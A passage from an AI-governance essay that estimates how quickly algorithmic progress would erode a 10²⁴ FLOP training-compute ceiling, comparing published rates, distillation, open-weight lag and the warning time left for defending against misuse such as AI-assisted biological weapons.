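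Several other things limit the danger. Specialists had to guide the models, choose among their proposals and test the results in a well-equipped laboratory. The developers also withheld some training data. Evo 2's training set left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells, so the model performed poorly on them. EvolutionaryScale removed viruses and some toxins from the data for the version of ESM3 that it released openly. Anyone who has a model's weights and suitable data can train it further, however, so withholding data is not a permanent barrier. Specialists may also become less necessary as general models learn to operate scientific software. Laboratory work should remain an obstacle for longer, since novices in Active Site's trial rarely completed the core tasks even with AI and a fully equipped laboratory.

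President Biden's 2023 order set a separate reporting threshold of 10²³ FLOP for biological models because they are trained with little compute. ESM3 and Evo 2 are about 10 and 20 times above that threshold but far below the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold for general models, which would not have covered either. Even the lower threshold would not have covered Evo 1. A compute limit that prevented the training of another model like Evo 1 would have to be near 10²² FLOP. Applied to all AI, that limit would forbid even some language models smaller than GPT-3, so any limit on this kind of ability has to depend on training data as well as compute.

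## How fast the compute needed for an ability falls

According to published estimates, the training compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of about 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would stop developers from reproducing an ability first seen at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for about 1.5 to 5.7 years. The estimates differ partly because the data are poor, and partly because some measure improvement in the best training methods while others measure how quickly smaller models catch up with larger ones.

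### How researchers measure the fall

Algorithmic progress means that newer models need less training compute to perform as well as older ones. Despite its name, the term also covers better training data. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho describes two ways to measure it. Researchers can pick a level of ability, find the least compute that any model has needed to reach it, and track how that figure falls over time. Or they can fit an equation that links compute, ability and release date across many models.

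Both methods require knowing how much compute each model took, which companies rarely disclose, and a benchmark that stays useful for years, which few do. With so little data, the choice of models can produce almost any rate. Google's Gemma 3 27B, released two years after the original GPT-4, outscored it with about a ninth of the compute, which implies a threefold reduction a year. By Ho's figures, GPT-5 matched Grok 4 after one month with a fifth of the compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall about 240 million-fold (5¹²) in a year. That is implausible, and Grok 4 probably used far more compute than it needed.

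The most cited estimate is now mainly of historical interest. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, studied 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and how well they predicted text from Wikipedia and another standard collection. In simplified form, they fitted

L = A / (N × e^(gt))^α + B / (S × e^(ht))^β

L is the prediction error, N the number of parameters, S the amount of training text and t the time in years. A, B, α and β are constants. The rates g and h describe how fast better methods make each parameter and each word of text more useful. Because training compute is proportional to N × S, the compute needed for a given error falls at the rate g + h and halves every ln 2 / (g + h) years. The estimated halving time was about eight months, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. This corresponds to the threefold yearly gain used in most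 of the calculations so far.

The study left out post-training, so it could not have captured the reasoning techniques of 2024. It also assumed that every developer had equally good methods at any given time. Ho concedes that this assumption is clearly false and could have made the estimate much too high or too low. A later calculation with updated data widened the interval to 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

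Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found a way around the short life of benchmarks. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale by assuming that

score = σ(α × (ability − difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 100 percent, and α describes how widely a benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. This method can compare two models that were never run on the same benchmark, as long as results from other models link their benchmarks. Epoch AI's capabilities index uses the same method.

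To separate methods from compute, they assumed that

ability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where b is the quality of the methods and k is the benefit of extra compute. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, since the models within each generation differed in size but shared the same training recipe. On average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the highest-scoring models. The compute needed for a fixed ability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year. When they followed the models with the best methods instead of the best scores, the answer was 9.

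This whole calculation depends on k, which is estimated from just twelve models. The first two Llama generations imply reductions of 5-fold and 4-fold a year, while the third implies 20-fold, and Ho, Denain and colleagues could not explain the difference. With statistical error included, their main estimate ranges from no reduction to 50-fold.

Ho's best guess in 2026 was that the compute needed falls tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. He found even this rate hard to reconcile with the visible changes in model design. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold yearly gain would make the newer model's methods about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs look fairly similar. Better data may explain much of the gap, since developers now filter their training text heavily and generate a good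 deal of it with other models.

### Catching up with an ability that already exists

The highest estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025). Scher, the first author of MIRI's draft treaty, asked how quickly developers reproduce an ability with less compute after someone has shown it is possible, not how much the best model would improve each year if nobody increased training compute.

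Catching up is easier partly because a larger model can generate training data for a smaller one, or the smaller model can be trained directly to imitate the larger one's outputs, which researchers call distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the larger model's performance with about 3 percent of the training compute. Developers also learn from the first model that a goal is achievable, and sometimes how its makers achieved it.

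Scher used compute estimates from Epoch AI and scores from an index combining ten benchmarks, for models released between 2023 and 2025. For each of several score levels, Scher drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The median line fell 16-fold a year. An average weighted toward the levels with better data fell almost 60-fold a year, or by half every two months. Individual lines fell between 2-fold and about 30,000-fold a year, and Scher settled on an overall estimate of 20-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

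One commenter objected that a few wasteful models, such as Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1, had created the steep lines. When Scher removed both, the weighted average was 44-fold and the median was still 16-fold, and the commenter withdrew that part of the criticism. The comparison still doesn't account for the possibility that newer models are better tuned to the benchmarks, or for reasoning models replacing some training compute with inference compute. Scher replied that inference costs little compared with what many attackers can spend, citing a study in which a successful software exploit cost about $24. The commenter still thought the method unreliable but expected a roughly 13-fold reduction over the following year, which is close to Scher's median.

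For a compute ceiling, the faster rate applies to dangerous abilities that some model already has, and the slower one to abilities that no model has reached, including transformative AI, so D and T can fall at different speeds. Suppose D is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, T is ten times higher and the ceiling is 10²⁴ FLOP. If both fall threefold a year, the ceiling stops excluding transformative AI 2.1 years after it stops excluding the dangerous ability. If D instead falls tenfold a year because small models can learn from large ones, the gap grows to 5.1 years. The worry that a ceiling would permit dangerous AI while holding back transformative AI is then more serious than if both fell at the same rate.

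A small model that learns from a larger one through distillation can approach the larger model's abilities but has no obvious way to surpass them. If nobody breaks the compute ceiling, distillation can therefore bring small models only roughly to the level of the best existing models. Developers also need access to the larger model. Companies can restrict that access, but Zhipu evaded restrictions by using fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's reasoning, and anyone can distill an open-weight model.

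### How long a ceiling would hold

If D falls by a factor of r each year, it is D / rᵗ after t years and reaches the ceiling C when

t = ln(D / C) / ln r

The table applies this to MIRI's proposed ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP. The two starting points are close to Epoch AI's estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5.

| Yearly reduction (r) | Basis of the rate | Years from 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Years from 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
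| 3 | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | 5.7 | 3.6 |
| 6 | Highest-scoring models on the combined scale | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| 10 | Ho's best guess, including post-training | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 16 | Catching up, median | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 60 | Catching up, weighted average | 1.5 | 1.0 |

If GPT-5 could already help novices with biological weapons when it came out in August 2025, a new model trained at the ceiling could match it by spring 2027 at Ho's rate, or by early 2029 at the threefold rate. At the fastest rate, a new model trained at the ceiling could already match it.

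Errors in D matter less than uncertainty about r. If the true starting point is ten times lower than the estimate, the delay shrinks by 2.1 years if the compute needed falls threefold a year, and by one year if it falls tenfold. Depending on r, the same ability could come under the ceiling within one government's term or only after the next.

The formula also assumes that r stays constant, which past data give little reason to expect. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. The index reflects compute as well as methods, but such a sudden change is hard to attribute to compute alone. The growing use of AI in research could raise r further, while a ceiling on compute could lower it by ruling out larger teacher models and larger experiments.

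If r varies from year to year, the product of the yearly factors must equal D / C. From 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, developers need a 500-fold reduction, which takes 2.7 years at a steady tenfold a year. If they gain tenfold in the first year, by learning from existing models, and threefold a year after that, it takes 4.6 years. A ceiling that also slowed research would therefore delay the ability noticeably longer than the table shows, so it matters how much of the progress depends on growing compute.

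### Gains that appear only at large scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that the most important algorithmic improvements helped large training runs much more than small ones. Most estimates assume that a better method helps equally at every size.

An improvement can be measured by the factor f by which it cuts the compute needed for the same result. If f is constant, one small-scale test is enough to measure it. If f grows with compute, a small test can badly understate f at larger scales. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of a method that cuts the compute needed by a factor of 2 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 1,000 at 10²⁵.

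Gundlach and colleagues first removed well-known improvements from a small modern model one at a time. Most of these improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. All of them together, along with the change to the Transformer, cut it by a factor of 7.9, well short of the 21.7 expected from multiplying the separate gains. The researchers then compared the Transformer at several sizes with the LSTM, the design it replaced. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

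Extended to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical size for a notable model in 2023, these curves could account for an efficiency gain of about 3,400-fold since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of that gain came from two changes that help more as compute grows, the Transformer and a better balance between model size and training data. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain over the same period may have been only about 20-fold, or 1.3-fold a year. The apparently steady progress therefore came largely from developers training with more compute, which increased the benefit of these two changes, rather than from a steady stream of new ideas.

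MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP is low by the standards of today's frontier, but it is almost 80 times the scale at which Gundlach and colleagues found the 3,400-fold gain. Developers who obeyed the ceiling would therefore keep all of that gain. They would lose future improvements that pay off only in larger runs, and they would no longer get more from existing methods by scaling up.

Scale dependence also matters less for catching up, because Scher tracked the compute that actual small models needed to reach a fixed score. Those reductions happened at the smaller scale, whatever caused them. Scale dependence is a stronger reason to doubt the rates that come from fitted equations, and so to expect T to fall more slowly under a ceiling than those rates imply.

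None of the experiments used more than about 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the curves have to be extrapolated over at least four more powers of ten, and a small error in their slopes becomes a large error in the result. The experiments also included no methods from after 2023 and did not test training data. Ho points out that models improved in the year before his article without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does.

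Freezing compute could slow the search for new methods as well as their use, because small experiments can mislead researchers about what works in large models. Reasoning training would probably have seemed a waste of time on a model the size of GPT-2. Ho also cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, on the opposite problem of ideas that work in small models but fail in large ones.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme version of the argument. Let A be the quality of the methods and M the training compute. The usual assumption is that capability equals A × M, so that better methods always help. Suppose instead that

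capability = min(A, M) × M

where min(A, M) is the smaller of the two. If A and M both start at 1, raising A to 10 changes nothing until M rises too. Once M reaches 10, capability jumps to 100. In such a world, a ceiling would stop progress soon after it took effect, however many researchers, human or artificial, kept working.

The same paper offers a reason to doubt that the real world is like this. Compute was growing quickly, so researchers had reason to look for methods that suited large models. Under a ceiling on compute, they would look for methods that work below it, and nobody knows how many they would find. Ho suspects that such methods are hard to find, since people would otherwise have found more of them already. That argument is weaker for data, because a team that writes better exercises for a model to practice on can improve a small model without discovering anything about scale.

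A ceiling would probably slow the fall in D somewhat and the fall in T more, but would not stop either. Barnett concludes that governments would need at least some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

### How quickly abilities spread

Open-weight models give a more direct measure of catching up, because anyone can test them. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's capabilities index, up from three months in its previous measurement in October 2025. The difference in scores was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

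The lag varies by skill. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity and about seven months for a test of understanding furniture assembly from photographs.

These models also run on cheaper hardware than they used to. In 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. Small models are especially likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks, so the lag in practical use may be longer.

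Neither measure shows how much compute was used to train the models, and an open-weight developer can close the gap with a large training run as well as with better methods. The difference hardly matters to someone who wants to misuse a model, because they can download it instead of training their own. The years in the table therefore provide protection only if the ceiling takes effect before any open-weight developer reaches the ability. For GPT-6 Astra's attack skills, the ceiling would have to take effect within a few months.

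### Time to prepare

When efficiency improvements reduce the compute needed for an ability, more people can afford to train a model that has it, and the largest developers can use the same improvements to train more capable models. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) argued in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that large developers will therefore tend to reach dangerous capabilities first. If those developers look for such capabilities and report what they find, governments and companies have some time to build defenses before the capabilities spread.

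Ho writes that soon after frontier models become good enough to help novices make biological weapons, the novices will have enough compute to train such models themselves. How soon depends on r. A developer who can afford 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP leads one who can afford 10²⁴ by 2.7 years if requirements fall tenfold a year, and by half that if they fall a hundredfold. Publishing the weights can shorten the lead to months.

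A ceiling would lengthen the warning time for abilities that closed models already have. Without one, defenders can expect an open-weight equivalent in roughly four to seven months. For an ability first seen at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, they would have between one and a half and almost six years if a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP took effect before an open-weight equivalent appeared and the original weights stayed secure. Defenders could use the existing model throughout that time.

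For abilities that no model has yet, a ceiling would delay the danger but remove most of the warning. Suppose a new ability needs 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP with today's methods. Without a ceiling, a large developer could find it now, and developers limited to 10²⁴ FLOP would catch up in 2.7 years if the compute needed fell tenfold a year. With a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody could find the ability until better methods had reduced the compute needed to that level. Progress might slow to threefold a year without larger models to learn from, in which case this would take 5.7 years. But a 10²⁴ FLOP run costs about a million dollars, so once one group succeeded, many others could follow as soon as they learned how. Society would gain three years, but it would have no working example to show what it should prepare for.

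Regulators could recover some of the warning by testing permitted models with far more inference compute than most attackers can afford, because a task that takes a model a lot of compute this year may take a better model much less next year. A halt in chip supply would preserve more of the warning, because the owners of the largest clusters could still train bigger models than anyone else and would still encounter new dangers first. This would help others only if the owners disclosed what they found.
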